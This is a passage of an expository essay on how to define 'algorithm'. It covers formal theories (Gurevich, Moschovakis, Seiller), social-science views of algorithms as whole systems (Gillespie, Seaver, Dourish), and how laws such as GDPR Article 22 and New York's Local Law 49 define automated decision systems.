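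He calls this object a *recursor*. It consists, roughly, of a system of equations in which the unknowns can appear on both sides, and a way to read the output from the system's solution. If there are several solutions, he takes the smallest, which gives answers only where the equations force them. For mergesort, we can find this solution by starting with a sorting function that gives no answers. Substituting it into the right-hand side of the equations produces a function that gives answers for lists of at most one item. Substituting that function adds answers for lists of two items, the next substitution adds lists of three and four, and so on. Two recursors count as the same if reordering the equations and relabelling the values can turn one into the other. Some recursors describe procedures that no machine could carry out, and Moschovakis accepts those as algorithms too.

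### The reply, and Vardi's truce

Blass and Gurevich (2002), in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, answered him with a dialogue between themselves and a character called Quisani. Their main objection is that the two equations specify what sorting is but give no method for doing it. Somebody could sort the list in a different way, check that the result satisfies the equations, and claim to have followed them.

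Moschovakis could reply that the equations plainly suggest splitting and merging. But Quisani runs into a problem, because the process for finding the smallest solution also splits and merges. It sorts every possible list of two items, then every possible list of three or four, long before it reaches the given list, so it makes far more comparisons than Moschovakis's limit allows. Moschovakis's technical definition of "implementation" has to exclude such processes, and in a similar example, the factorial, Quisani finds that the process does seem to fail the definition. Blass and Gurevich think that once the equations have enough added conditions to exclude the unintended methods, the result is what they would call an algorithm, and an abstract state machine can express it.

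They also wrote the machine, whose program creates a new agent, a "vassal", whenever a list must be sorted or merged. The vassal does that one job and reports to the "lord" that created it. To sort 5, 2, 7, 1, the first agent creates two vassals, and each of these creates two more. The program doesn't specify which vassal works first, so it covers the left-first machine, the right-first machine and the one that sorts both halves at once. Counting the agents that merge gives the same limit on comparisons.

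This reply deals with the question of which machine is mergesort, but it uses many agents working in no fixed order, while the original theorem was about sequential algorithms. For this reason, Börger and Schewe (2020), in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*, find it unconvincing. They think Blass and Gurevich should have admitted that the theory did not yet cover recursive algorithms, and they see machines with many independent agents as more than mergesort needs. They add a postulate for algorithms that call copies of themselves, and prove that abstract state machines with an added "call" instruction match all such algorithms.

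Börger and Schewe also correct a misreading behind much of the quarrel. Gurevich defines a sequential algorithm by the three postulates. His machines are only one notation that fits this definition, and other formal languages would work as well. Moschovakis's complaint that algorithms are not machines is therefore weaker against the postulates than against the common habit of equating an algorithm with a Turing machine.

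Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, heard both men speak at a symposium in 2011 and proposed accepting both definitions. In *What Is an Algorithm?*, Vardi (2012) notes that each theory can model the other's objects, and compares this to physics, where a particle also behaves as a wave. He thinks an algorithm is both an abstract state machine and a recursor, and that neither fully describes it. The dispute reminded him of the long-running argument between programmers who write commands and programmers who write equations.

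Börger and Schewe call this comment "almost cynical", which seems harsh. But the two theories differ in more than style, because they disagree about how much an author has to settle before there is an algorithm. Moschovakis is content with the equations and leaves the rest to implementations, while Gurevich also wants to know what step comes next. In his 2011 paper he asks how a recursor for powers would work out 3². A programmer would reduce 3² to 3 × 3¹, then 3¹ to 3 × 3⁰. The recursor's official meaning starts by finding x⁰ for every x, then x¹ for every x, with no instruction about when to stop. Gurevich still finds recursors useful for proving things about algorithms, and mergesort shows that they are.

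### A notion that is still growing

When asked whether "algorithm" can be defined rigorously, Gurevich answers yes and no. He says yes for kinds of algorithm that have matured. Sequential algorithms have their postulates, and in *Abstract State Machines Capture Parallel Algorithms*, Blass and Gurevich proved a similar theorem for algorithms in which many processes move in step.

Yuri Gurevich argues that the general notion of an algorithm cannot be defined exactly while it is still expanding. His co-author Andreas Blass suggested comparing it with "number", which first meant the positive whole numbers and was later extended to fractions, real numbers, complex numbers and several kinds of infinite number. Mathematicians can say exactly what a real number is without having an exact definition of "number" in general. The notion of an algorithm has similarly grown beyond sequential algorithms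 to include parallel, distributed, analogue and quantum ones, and nobody knows which kinds will come next.

In 2008 Gurevich and Nachum Dershowitz added a fourth postulate, which limits the information the starting state can contain, and derived the Church–Turing thesis from the four. Peter Shor, a leading researcher in quantum computing, objected that the postulates covered neither random nor quantum computation, so "these axioms are actually false in the real world". Gurevich replied in his 2025 paper that the postulates describe the notion of an algorithm that logicians shared from the 1930s to the 1950s. A definition can be right and still leave things out, so the useful question about the postulates is which algorithms satisfy them.

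Gurevich begins his treatment of the newer kinds of algorithm with coin tossing. He keeps to the traditional view that an algorithm is deterministic, so the toss must happen outside it. The algorithm queries an *oracle*, an outside source that supplies answers, and continues with whatever answer it receives.

Gurevich applies this to a test for prime numbers. To test n, the procedure draws a random whole number a between 2 and n − 2, multiplies n − 1 copies of a together, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is anything other than 1, n is not prime. If it is 1, the procedure draws again, up to a chosen number of times. For n = 15, drawing 2 gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. Only 4 and 11, two of the twelve possible draws, leave a remainder of 1, so the chance that three draws in a row fail to show that 15 is not prime is 1 in 216. (Working versions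 add a further check, because this one is much more likely to fail for certain rare non-prime numbers.) The oracle draws a, and the rest is an ordinary step-by-step procedure.

Choices that are not random are also treated as coming from outside the algorithm. For example, the classical ruler-and-compass method for drawing a tangent to a circle from a point outside it tells the reader to choose either of the two points where two circles cross. Even the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm is interactive in this sense, because it has no instructions for finding a remainder and has to get one from outside. Quantum circuits are interactive too, because they use operations without describing how to perform them.

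Gurevich grants that one could instead widen the word to include algorithms that toss their own coins, just as mathematicians widened "number". Thomas Haigh took that position on the historians' mailing list. The two would rarely disagree about a particular program, but they differ on where the algorithm ends and its environment begins. Gurevich draws the boundary narrowly. If a video app waits for a viewer's next swipe, he would place the viewer in the algorithm's environment, which is close to the opposite of the system sense.

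The theory of algorithms that query an oracle during a step is not finished. Two steps can begin and end in the same states but send the oracle different queries, so the postulate of sequential time needs more than a minor change. Blass and Gurevich published long papers on this in 2006 and 2007, and by 2025 they were finishing a shorter version.

### When are two algorithms the same?

A definition of "algorithm" ought to help people count algorithms. The logician Richard Shore once asked for a definition that would let people determine whether two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm or different algorithms for the same function. He listed this among problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky", and Blass and colleagues think he was right.

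The natural approach is to sort all programs into separate families and call each family an algorithm. This works only if, whenever A is the same as B and B is the same as C, A is also the same as C. Blass and colleagues argue that the everyday notion of sameness does not meet this requirement, because a chain of tiny changes can connect two plainly different algorithms. They also argue that reasonable people disagree about particular cases and that the answer depends on what they want the algorithm for.

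Euclid's method gives such a chain if each step subtracts the smaller number from the larger up to k times, stopping early when too little is left. This is Euclid's own procedure when k is 1 and, for any numbers people are likely to try by hand, the division version when k is a billion. Few people would say that changing k from 500 to 501 makes a new algorithm. But if increasing k by one never makes a new algorithm, the subtraction and division versions are the same algorithm, which contradicts the view that they are different.

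Gurevich's test for sameness, which requires the same states, starting states and next steps, is not meant to settle this, and it gives some odd results. It separates a procedure that sets x to 1 and then y to 2 from one that does these in the opposite order, yet it can equate procedures that do very different amounts of work. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no entries, in which a procedure follows the answers from the top through six entries to a result. An abstract state machine can do this in one step. The proof of Gurevich's theorem produces another machine for the same job, with a separate instruction for each of the 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) ways to fill in the entries. From any given state, both machines reach the same next state in one step, so they count as equivalent. Blass and colleagues accept this, and say that anyone who cares about the number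 of lookups should record them in the state.

Later work makes the match between algorithm and machine closer. In *Exact Exploration*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2009) describe a program that looks for duplicate files by comparing their sizes first and reading the contents only if the sizes agree. The machine from the original proof would compare the contents every time. They prove that there is always a machine that examines exactly the same parts of the state as the algorithm.

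The philosopher Walter Dean doubts that a better test would find the right answer, because there may not be one. Computer scientists name algorithms and prove things about them, as if algorithms were objects. Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, compares this to an old puzzle about numbers. Set theorists can define the number 2 as a set with two members or as a set with one, and arithmetic works either way, so it makes little sense to ask how many members 2 really has. Likewise, if Euclid's algorithm were a particular Turing machine, it would have a definite number of internal states, and nobody who uses the algorithm thinks it does. Dean concludes that the way people use the names of algorithms does not determine which mathematical objects those names refer to.

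One way around the problem is to measure the distance between two programs instead of asking for a yes or a no. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2026; first posted in 2025) defines such a distance. It uses transformations that rewrite programs without ever changing what any program computes, such as adding a comment. Each transformation has a complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description. A chain of transformations turns one program into another, and the chain's complexity is that of its most complex transformation. The distance between the two programs is the lowest complexity of any such chain.

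A transformation has to be safe for every program. Without this requirement, every distance would be small, because simple steps could turn any program into any other. One could copy the second program into the first as a comment, one character at a time, and then flip a switch so that the comment runs and the old program becomes the comment. Flipping the switch is safe only if the two programs compute the same function, which no general method can check. A safe version would need built-in information about the particular programs, which would make it complex.

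Doubrovinski proves that distances between programs for the same function can be arbitrarily large. He also proves that, for any function that gives answers for infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate these distances even coarsely, including one that could determine whether any given program halts. The distance would also do little to separate Euclid's algorithm from other methods. The distance between two programs cannot greatly exceed the combined length of their shortest descriptions, so the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's algorithm are close together. But the method of counting down from the smaller number is also close to them, because it is just as short, even though everyone regards it as a different procedure.

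### Seiller's diagrams

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives a more satisfying answer for Euclid's algorithm. He defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of points and arrows, with each arrow labelled by an operation on some kind of data. In the remainder version, the labels include "check that y is not 0" and "replace x with the remainder of x divided by y". A program implements the algorithm if one can build it by replacing each arrow with a small program that performs the arrow's operation.

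A loop that keeps subtracting is one way to fill in the "remainder" arrow, so every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version. The reverse is false, because a program could find the remainder by long division instead. The subtraction version is therefore a special case of the remainder version, roughly as a square is a special case of a rectangle.

Seiller's approach also accounts for the Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes and can hardly divide except by subtracting. Its program implements both versions, so there is no need to decide which one it is. One program can implement many algorithms, some more specific than others, so sorting programs into separate families cannot work.

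Seiller represents mergesort with a diagram in which a single arrow stands for sorting both halves. The diagram leaves open which half is sorted first, and the left-first and right-first versions are special cases. This answers Moschovakis's complaint about arbitrary machines. The recursion fits Seiller's definition less well. He has to put the diagram inside its own "sort" arrow again and again, which produces an infinite diagram, but his definition requires a finite one.

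Read literally, the definition also makes every trained neural network an algorithm, since a diagram could set out all its multiplications and additions. Seiller thinks this clashes with how mathematicians and computer scientists use the word, because for them an algorithm is also something people can understand and pass on. So he adds a test for whether a program has a *succinct* algorithm, one whose description is much shorter than the program. By a standard counting argument, the proportion of programs that have one shrinks towards zero as programs get longer.

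That result does not show that trained networks lack succinct algorithms. It counts all programs of a given length, almost none of which anyone would write, and training does not pick among them at random. Seiller treats the question as open and suggests that finding a succinct algorithm in a network would be a strong form of explanation. The toy spam filter has one, because its calculation fits in a sentence. Whether a model with billions of weights has one depends on the particular model, so no definition can settle it in advance.

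### What the definitions are for

Hill's objection that formal definitions do not inform the public is hard to dispute. Someone refused a loan by a bank gains nothing from learning that a finite list of expressions determines each step of the bank's software, because the software would meet the postulates whether or not it was fair.

Gurevich, Moschovakis and others wanted a mathematical definition for technical purposes. Moschovakis wants results about the speed of algorithms that do not depend on a choice of machine. Seiller hopes that people could prove an algorithm correct once and apply the proof to every program that implements it. In *Algorithms: A Quest for Absolute Definitions* (2003), Blass and Gurevich list the specification, validation and verification of software and hardware as uses for a definition. This work involves writing down exactly what a system should do and checking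 that it does.

In 1998 Microsoft Research invited Gurevich to set up a group to apply abstract state machines to real software. The group built a tool called Spec Explorer. Engineers could use it to write an exact, high-level description of a program, run the description, and test the program against it. Testers and Bill Gates liked the tool, but most developers would not take the time to learn it.

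In 2004 the European Commission ruled against Microsoft, whose products used internal Windows protocols that outside developers could not see. Microsoft had to produce precise specifications of those protocols, and its Windows division used Spec Explorer to produce thousands of pages of them. Gurevich calls the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for the EU because web services and cloud computing were already making the protocols less important. Still, the regulators got an exact account of what the software did without first having to agree on what an algorithm is.

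## The view that the algorithm is the whole system, people included

Gurevich would count a person swiping through a video app as part of the algorithm's environment. Many social scientists who study such apps count that person as part of the algorithm itself, along with the engineers, the managers and the data. They know the computer scientists' definition but object that it leaves out nearly everything people argue about when they argue about algorithms.

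### Where the values come in

In *Algorithm*, the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie starts with what engineers mean by the word and asks how much that meaning covers. If a search company wants to show people the most relevant results, it has to turn "relevant" into something a computer can measure, such as the chance that a user clicks on one of the first five links. Engineers call this restatement a model, although nothing has been trained yet. They need an algorithm only after that, to do the adding and sorting quickly.

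Several algorithms can usually do the same job, as Haigh pointed out about sorting. Under the engineers' strict definition, studying the politics of algorithms would mean studying the politics of choosing Shell sort, which begins by comparing entries that are far apart, over bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring entries. Haigh concluded that critics were blaming the wrong thing, whereas Gillespie concludes that they must be using the word "algorithm" for something else.

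Alphabetical order is also a misleadingly easy case, because anyone can check it. Search results have no correct order, so the designers have to choose a target instead, such as a rate of clicks, and decide how high to set it. The training data involve more decisions. People label the examples, either deliberately or by clicking on some results and ignoring others, and if somebody discarded one kind of example as unimportant, the system may do badly on that kind. Engineers who want better results seldom write a new algorithm. They adjust settings, such as how much more a word counts if it appears in a page's title, and each setting requires a small judgment about what matters.

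In public debate, "algorithm" refers to the whole system, including the people in it. Gillespie finds this understandable, because a journalist can ask what Facebook's algorithm is doing to its users without first finding out which part is responsible, and designers themselves sometimes use the word this way. But the journalist may then look for the politics in the procedure itself, which is the least political part of the system. In *Keyword* (2016), the published version of the essay, Gillespie admits that scholars are "more ready to proclaim the impact of algorithms than to say what they are".

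### A feed, from its goal to its moderators

In August 2026 the social network X published production code for its "For You" feed, giving outsiders a rare look at the parts of a working system. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, the release included a model called Phoenix, the ranking weights in use, and the filters that can keep a post out of strangers' feeds. Copying the link to a post counts forty times as much as liking it. The code also has bonuses for new authors and penalties for negative reactions. These ranking weights are settings that the company can change, unlike the learned weights inside a trained model.

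A much simpler feed shows what such a setting does. Suppose a trained model predicts the chance that a reader will like each post and the chance that they will copy its link. The program multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 40, adds the results, and ranks the posts by total. A joke that 30 per cent of readers would like and nobody would copy scores 0.30. A news report that 5 per cent would like and 1 per cent would copy scores 0.05 + 0.40, or 0.45, and ranks above the joke. If a manager cuts the 40 to 20, the report scores 0.25 and the joke ranks first, although the predictions and the sorting procedure are the same as before.

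| Part of the feed | What it is | Technical sense | System sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the company wants, such as longer visits | Outside | Inside |
| Measure of the goal | Treating likes and copied links as signs of success | Outside | Inside |
| Data | Records of what users did with earlier posts | Outside, as input | Inside |
| Training algorithm | The procedure that fits the model to those records | An algorithm | Inside |
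| Trained model | The calculation that predicts likes and copied links | An algorithm, with learned numbers | Inside |
| Ranking weights | The 1 and the 40 | Outside, as input | Inside |
| Ranking | Adding up scores and sorting the posts | An algorithm | Inside |
| Filters | Rules for holding posts back | The checking is an algorithm, the choice of rules is not | Inside |
| Program and servers | Code running on the company's machines | Outside | Inside |
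| Engineers and managers | The people who choose and change the settings | Outside | Inside |
| Moderators | Staff who review posts and remove some by hand | Outside | Inside |
| Users | The people whose clicks become the data | Outside | Disputed |

The feed contains several algorithms in the technical sense, along with many things that are not algorithms. In the system sense, everything in the table makes up a single algorithm, though the last row is disputed. The table includes moderators because companies remove some obscene images with software and others by hand, and Gillespie warns against treating the two as the same.

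The release went well beyond X's earlier ones. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*, citing TechCrunch, puts the code at ten to fifteen times its former size and describes a new tool that tells users whether X's systems have limited the visibility of their posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, had also promised that outside reviewers would check that the running system matched the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). There was reason for caution, since X's previous offers of openness had fallen short, as Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, and even a perfect match would last only until somebody changed a setting.

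### The people who keep changing it

*What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, by the anthropologist Nick Seaver (2018), describes an engineer called Brad, whose team generated endless playlists for a music recommendation company. Brad tested the playlists by listening to them. He changed how much popularity or tempo counted, put in some songs, and, if the result sounded good, asked a teammate to listen. Then the whole team and its product manager tried it, then the rest of the company, and then a small group of users who did not know they were testing anything. If those users listened less, the manager could undo the change.

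The procedure that picks the songs is only a small part of why a listener heard a particular song. Brad's taste and the manager's figures are also part of the explanation. Seaver thinks the same is true of machine learning, because people still decide which data to use, how many errors to accept and what counts as a good recommendation. If a system seems to have no human in the loop, he advises critics to "look for a bigger loop".

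He also paid attention to how engineers talked. He reports, in a passage in Quartz's *The biggest buzzword in Silicon Valley doesn’t make any sense*, that they sometimes used "algorithm" for teams of people and their decisions, and sometimes for puzzling behaviour in the code that seemed to come from nowhere. They rarely meant "a specific technical object like bubble sort". This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to adopt the professionals' technical definition, since the professionals mostly don't follow it at work.

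In *Algorithms as culture*, Seaver concludes that algorithms are "multiples", an idea he takes partly from the philosopher Annemarie Mol. For Mol, people create different versions of a thing through what they do with it, and those versions need not add up to a single object. Computer scientists treat an algorithm as a concept that doesn't depend on the details of any one program. Campaigners who demand that a company open up its algorithm treat it as a locked box.

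*Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), an interview published by Social Science Space, gives the example of a dating site. A user has a theory about how the site matches people and clicks accordingly. The theory is wrong, but the clicks still change the user's matches, though perhaps not in the way the user hoped, because the site personalises matches from what users do. The engineers then have to allow for people who behave like this, so the user's false belief about the system has helped to change it.

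This is good evidence that users belong in the last row of the table, but weaker evidence that there are several algorithms. Seaver accepts that the user was technically wrong, which is possible only if the algorithm exists apart from the user's idea of it. He could answer that nobody at a large company sees the whole algorithm either, and that he can't point to any one thing as the real algorithm, the one with the social consequences. That seems fair for a feed but not for Euclid's algorithm, because two people who disagree about what it does with 1071 and 462 can work it out by hand.

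Seaver also argues that computer scientists object to the wider use because academic fields guard their territory by correcting other people's vocabulary, and he admits that he could do the same with the word "culture". Engineers don't mind when another engineer uses "algorithm" loosely, but they may decide that an anthropologist who does so doesn't know the subject. He is probably right about that, but a distinction that people use to keep others out can still be useful.

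### The case for a narrower word

Paul Dourish, in *Algorithms and their others*, shares most of these concerns but would keep the technical term distinct. Dourish, who trained in computer science, starts from the title of Niklaus Wirth's 1975 book, *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*. A data structure is a way of arranging data so that a procedure can work on it, such as the alphabetical list that binary search needs. In Wirth's equation, an algorithm is one part of a program and does nothing on its own.

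Real programs also contain a lot that Wirth's equation leaves out. A program that sorts names has to read a file from a disk, check for errors, respond if the user interrupts it, and keep a log. Computer scientists would not call most of this an algorithm, although it is all code that runs automatically. So the two senses differ even when applied only to software, without counting the staff. The algorithm can also be hard to find in the code. The method that prevents congestion on internet connections can be described neatly on paper, but it governs two computers at opposite ends of a connection, which may be running code from different organisations.

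Because Dourish uses "algorithm" narrowly, he can say that an algorithm stayed the same while the system around it changed. The nuclear powers no longer explode weapons to test them, so they test new designs by simulation. Faster computers make new simulations practical, and those make new designs possible, while the algorithm stays the same. Someone who called the whole system the algorithm would have to say that the algorithm had changed, and then explain which part of it changed.

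Another of his examples supports both views. Activists in the Occupy Wall Street movement noticed that it never became a "trending topic" on Twitter, and some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied it but could not explain the absence. They knew which factors counted and by how much, but they had no minute-by-minute record of what everybody else had been posting. The list of topics also affected those posts, because people repost what they see on it. A reader of Wirth would say that the explanation lay in the data, not the algorithm. A defender of the system sense would say that the engineers had explained the algorithm as they defined it, but not why the topic was missing, which was what people wanted to know.

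Dourish favors the engineers' meaning of "algorithm", though he does not claim it is the true one. He argues that researchers who study a profession should respect its terms, and that engineers are unlikely to listen to criticism of "algorithms" from people who mean something else by the word. Seaver's fieldwork suggests that engineers rarely use the word precisely themselves, which weakens the first reason. The second reason still holds, because engineers who use the word loosely among themselves can dismiss a critic for doing the same.

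Burke (2019), in *Occluded algorithms*, compares the two meanings. The "structural programming" definition is close to computer scientists' usage and fits Wirth's project of building programs from cleanly separated pieces. The "systemic" definition is informal and comes from what ethnographers have heard people say about software, at work and elsewhere. Programmers separate algorithms from social questions much as they separate algorithms from data structures, and Burke argues that this makes code clearer and more transparent. Burke rejects the suspicion that they do it to protect their profession and escape responsibility.

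X's release illustrates this argument well. Because the weights were in a separate configuration, outsiders could learn that a copied link counts as much as forty likes. If programmers had scattered the same numbers through the code, the company could have published all of it and still revealed much less.

The two meanings still have something in common, as a 2019 inkdroid blog post about Burke's paper points out. A programmer can sort a list in Python with one command, without knowing what method it uses. A Facebook user who takes the order of the feed at face value is in much the same position. Both use "algorithm" to refer to complicated workings they don't see.

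### What the standard definition leaves to argue about

Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, treat the definition of an algorithm as a political problem. They begin with a loop that the sociologist Malte Ziewitz described. Critics say that algorithms are powerful and should be regulated. Regulators then find that nobody can see how algorithms work, which makes algorithms seem even more powerful, and the critics call for regulation again.

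Jaton and Vinck trace the trouble to the textbook definition of an algorithm as a method for turning inputs into outputs so as to solve a problem as well as possible. Under this definition, people can argue about the code, the data and the quality of the solution, but the problem itself is already fixed. Complaints about bias and secrecy go straight to experts and officials. Following Bruno Latour, who studied how science enters politics, Jaton and Vinck think such issues sometimes need an open conflict in which people find out who their allies and adversaries are. They see no such conflict over algorithms, because the definition includes too little to show people whom to oppose.

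Their evidence is a diary from an image-processing laboratory that Jaton joined as an ethnographer in 2013. A team there wanted a program to detect which parts of a photograph stand out. To build it, they needed a "ground truth", the laboratory's term for a collection of photographs with the right answers. None existed for the problem as they saw it, so they made one. They gathered 800 images and paid about 300 online workers to mark them, on a budget of around €1,000, or a little over €3 per worker. Two members of the team, one of them Jaton, then spent a month turning the marks into usable answers.

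The team used part of the collection to set up the algorithm and the rest to test it. As expected, their algorithm beat those from other laboratories, because only theirs had the new answers to learn from. Reviewers noticed this advantage and rejected the team's paper. One of the researchers complained that the field kept rewarding good algorithms for badly posed problems.

Jaton and Vinck infer that whoever makes the ground truth decides much of what the algorithm will do. They also find people with reasons to take sides, including the online workers, doctoral students under pressure to beat the latest score, and the technology companies that sponsor the conferences and can use the published results.

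Jaton's diary is persuasive, but it is a better argument for adding terms than for widening the meaning of "algorithm". His breakthrough was noticing a term his colleagues used in front of him every day. The team called their product a model or an algorithm and did not much mind which. People who want to argue about the €3, or about who chose the photographs, need words for those things, but they don't need a wider definition of "algorithm". It is still fair to complain that people who learn only the textbook definition have little reason to ask about such things.

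### Where the system ends, and who answers for it

If the algorithm includes the staff, the data and the users, it is hard to say what is outside it. Seaver's opening definition in the interview, that an algorithm is "whatever someone says it is", excludes nothing. His advice to look for a bigger loop has the same difficulty, because advertisers influence a feed's goal, shareholders influence the managers, and the day's news changes what people post.

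Gillespie himself asks why only some systems of people, machines and procedures count as "algorithmic", when such systems produced market forecasts and official statistics long before they produced search rankings. He answers that a system is algorithmic when people have turned the matter into quantities and agreed beforehand to let fixed steps settle it. This definition is broad enough that an assembly line might qualify, but it excludes a decision that an official makes by feel. He does not think procedure is always worse than personal judgment, since someone who faces a nepotistic official may well wish for more procedure.

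A narrower definition would include only what the people who run a system can change. Seaver comes close to this when he observes that feeds and recommenders depend on people who can alter them or switch them off. This definition would include the goal, the settings and the moderators' instructions but exclude the day's news and the users, though Seaver might not accept leaving out the users.

Responsibility is the harder test, because companies benefit from the word "algorithm". People associate it with mathematics, so an algorithm's ranking can seem more impartial than an editor's choice. Gillespie argues that the word also makes the process sound separate from the company, which can take credit when it works and blame it when it fails. Hill, who wants the narrow definition, objects to the same excuse when she writes about j-algorithms. The two camps agree about the harm but not the remedy.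 Under Hill's approach, the company would have to say "our data" or "our managers" instead of "the algorithm". Seaver would let the company keep the word but insist that it includes the managers.

Seaver's best example is from 2015, when the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled a picture of him and a friend, both African American, as "gorillas". Some critics said that the algorithm itself could not be racist. Seaver calls this a category error, like insisting that there is no racism without racist individuals, and points to the people who chose the training pictures and tested the system. A Google manager replied to Alciné within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. According to a later report that Seaver cites, engineers had simply blocked the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. Describing an algorithm that runs on its own could not explain these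 events.

If "algorithm" means the whole system, people included, a critic turns to Google sooner. Using Haigh's separate words for the parts, the critic can then ask who at Google chose the pictures.

Defining the algorithm as the whole system also gives people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Seaver describes the Facebook feed as the result of "a great pile of human decisions", and among so many decisions no single one looks decisive. A bad playlist might be due to Brad, his teammates, or the listeners whose habits the company measured. But the product manager could withdraw the playlist, and that power is a better reason to hold someone responsible than having played some part in the system.

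Gillespie observes that critics who say "Facebook's algorithm" often just mean Facebook. This usage has the merit of assigning the decision to an organisation that can be held accountable. *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, a reader's notes on Seaver's 2017 article, records his caution that outsiders talk as if a company were a single speaker, when it may have thousands of employees in groups that barely coordinate. A company can therefore be responsible for a ranking that none of its staff intended. To establish that responsibility, a court would need to know who ran the system and who could have changed it, but it would not need to decide whether the moderators were part of the algorithm.

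## The view that effects matter more than the definition, and how laws define the term

A court can decide who is responsible for a ranking without defining "algorithm." Legislators have less freedom because they must describe in advance what a rule covers. On the effects view, that description should focus much more on a system's effects on people than on the kind of calculation it uses.

### Why technique is a poor place to draw the line

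In *What is an "algorithm"? It depends whom you ask*, Lum and Chowdhury (2021) distinguish the training algorithm from the trained model. They point out that the effects depend on the data and on where people use the model, so an algorithm that does good in one setting can have very different effects in another.

Even sorting by date can have very different effects depending on where it is used. On a photo-sharing site, newest-first order shows people their friends' latest pictures. In a recruiter's inbox with 500 job applications, the same order can determine who gets an interview. If the recruiter stops after reading fifty, the 450 people who applied earliest have no chance. An inspector could examine the sorting procedure closely without finding anything wrong with it.

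People who hold the effects view conclude that rules should be based on consequences. They can add that a rule about technique is easy to avoid. Suppose a recruiter ranks applicants in a spreadsheet by multiplying years of experience by 3 and adding a test mark out of 100. Someone with ten years and a mark of 60 scores 90, and someone with two years and a mark of 80 scores 86. The 3 might be the recruiter's own guess, or it might come from a statistical analysis of past employees. A law limited to statistics and machine learning would cover the spreadsheet only if the 3 came from the analysis, even though the same formula would reject the same people. A law limited to complex systems would not cover the spreadsheet in either case.

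The legal scholar Rashida Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, makes two further criticisms of definitions that list techniques. These definitions depend on judges, officials and the public knowing what terms such as "linear regression" and "neural networks" mean, and they describe the technology of the year they were written. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for instance, names regression, deep learning and neural nets among its examples. Richardson also thinks "algorithm" is the wrong word for these laws because it is far too broad, covering even the standard solution to a Rubik's Cube.

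Many lawmakers now use the term "automated decision system" instead of "algorithm" for software that makes or influences decisions about people. This avoids the dispute over what counts as an algorithm, but they then have to specify how much the software must influence a decision for the law to apply.

### Algorithms that decide and algorithms that advise

In 2017 a British House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into algorithms in decision-making, but an early election cut it short. James Davenport of the University of Bath had coordinated the evidence from two professional societies, and he summarised it in *The Debate about Algorithms* (2017), published by the IMA, a society of mathematicians. He distinguishes, among other things, between determinative and advisory algorithms.

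The income tax formula is determinative because it fixes what a person owes. So is the Duckworth–Lewis method, which resets the target after an interruption in a one-day cricket match. An advisory algorithm gives its result to a person, who then decides. Davenport adds that this person may simply rubber-stamp the advice, which makes the algorithm determinative in practice, whatever its makers call it.

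He uses the American case of Paul Zilly to show how much advice can matter. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in prison, but the judge looked at a score from a proprietary program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, overturned the agreement and imposed two years. The score was only advice, yet it affected Zilly far more than Duckworth–Lewis affects most cricketers. Whether an algorithm makes the decision is therefore a separate question from how much it affects people, and a law can apply either test or both.

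Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a "decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right depends on both the automation and the effect of the decision, but not on the technique used. It applies when a bank refuses a mortgage without anyone looking at the application, whether the refusal came from a neural network or a simple handwritten rule. But a sentence like Zilly's would fall outside a rule worded this way, because a judge imposed it.

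Davenport expected a lot of litigation over people who rubber-stamp decisions. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, written for the Council of Europe, law professor Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) writes that officials may do this because they lack the time, context or skill to disagree, and because following the computer reduces their own responsibility. He thinks many discrimination risks are similar whether a system decides or only advises.

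The form of the advice matters too. Davenport notes that some university departments recheck the scripts of students who fail by 1 per cent or less. They can do this because they see the mark. A clerk who sees only the word "refuse" cannot tell a narrow failure from a hopeless one, and so has little basis for disagreeing.

### The task force that could not agree on what to count

New York City was the first place in the United States to create an official body to study its own automated decision systems. The effort began when James Vacca, a council member who had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the results of city software, introduced a bill in August 2017. It would have made agencies publish the source code of any "algorithm or any other method of automated processing system of data". According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical account that Richardson edited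 for the AI Now Institute, the council dropped the source-code requirement in December and asked for a task force to make recommendations instead. The bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018, without the mayor's signature.

The law defined an automated decision system as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that people use "to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) illustrated a problem with this definition in its final report. Read literally, it might cover an internet search, or a spreadsheet formula that an employee uses to add up figures.

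Some members wanted to keep the definition broad, because a narrower one might leave out something that deserved scrutiny. Others feared that a broad definition would waste the city's attention on spreadsheets and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. The members considered alternatives for many months and never agreed on one.

Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, think the city made the disagreement worse by being reluctant to provide data on the systems it already used, which left members to argue about definitions in the abstract. Some had wanted to look at real examples from the start, but others objected that they couldn't choose examples without a workable definition, and raised legal and privacy concerns. The task force's main difficulty was deciding which systems to include, yet in the end it reviewed only four, from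 the transportation, education, police and fire departments.

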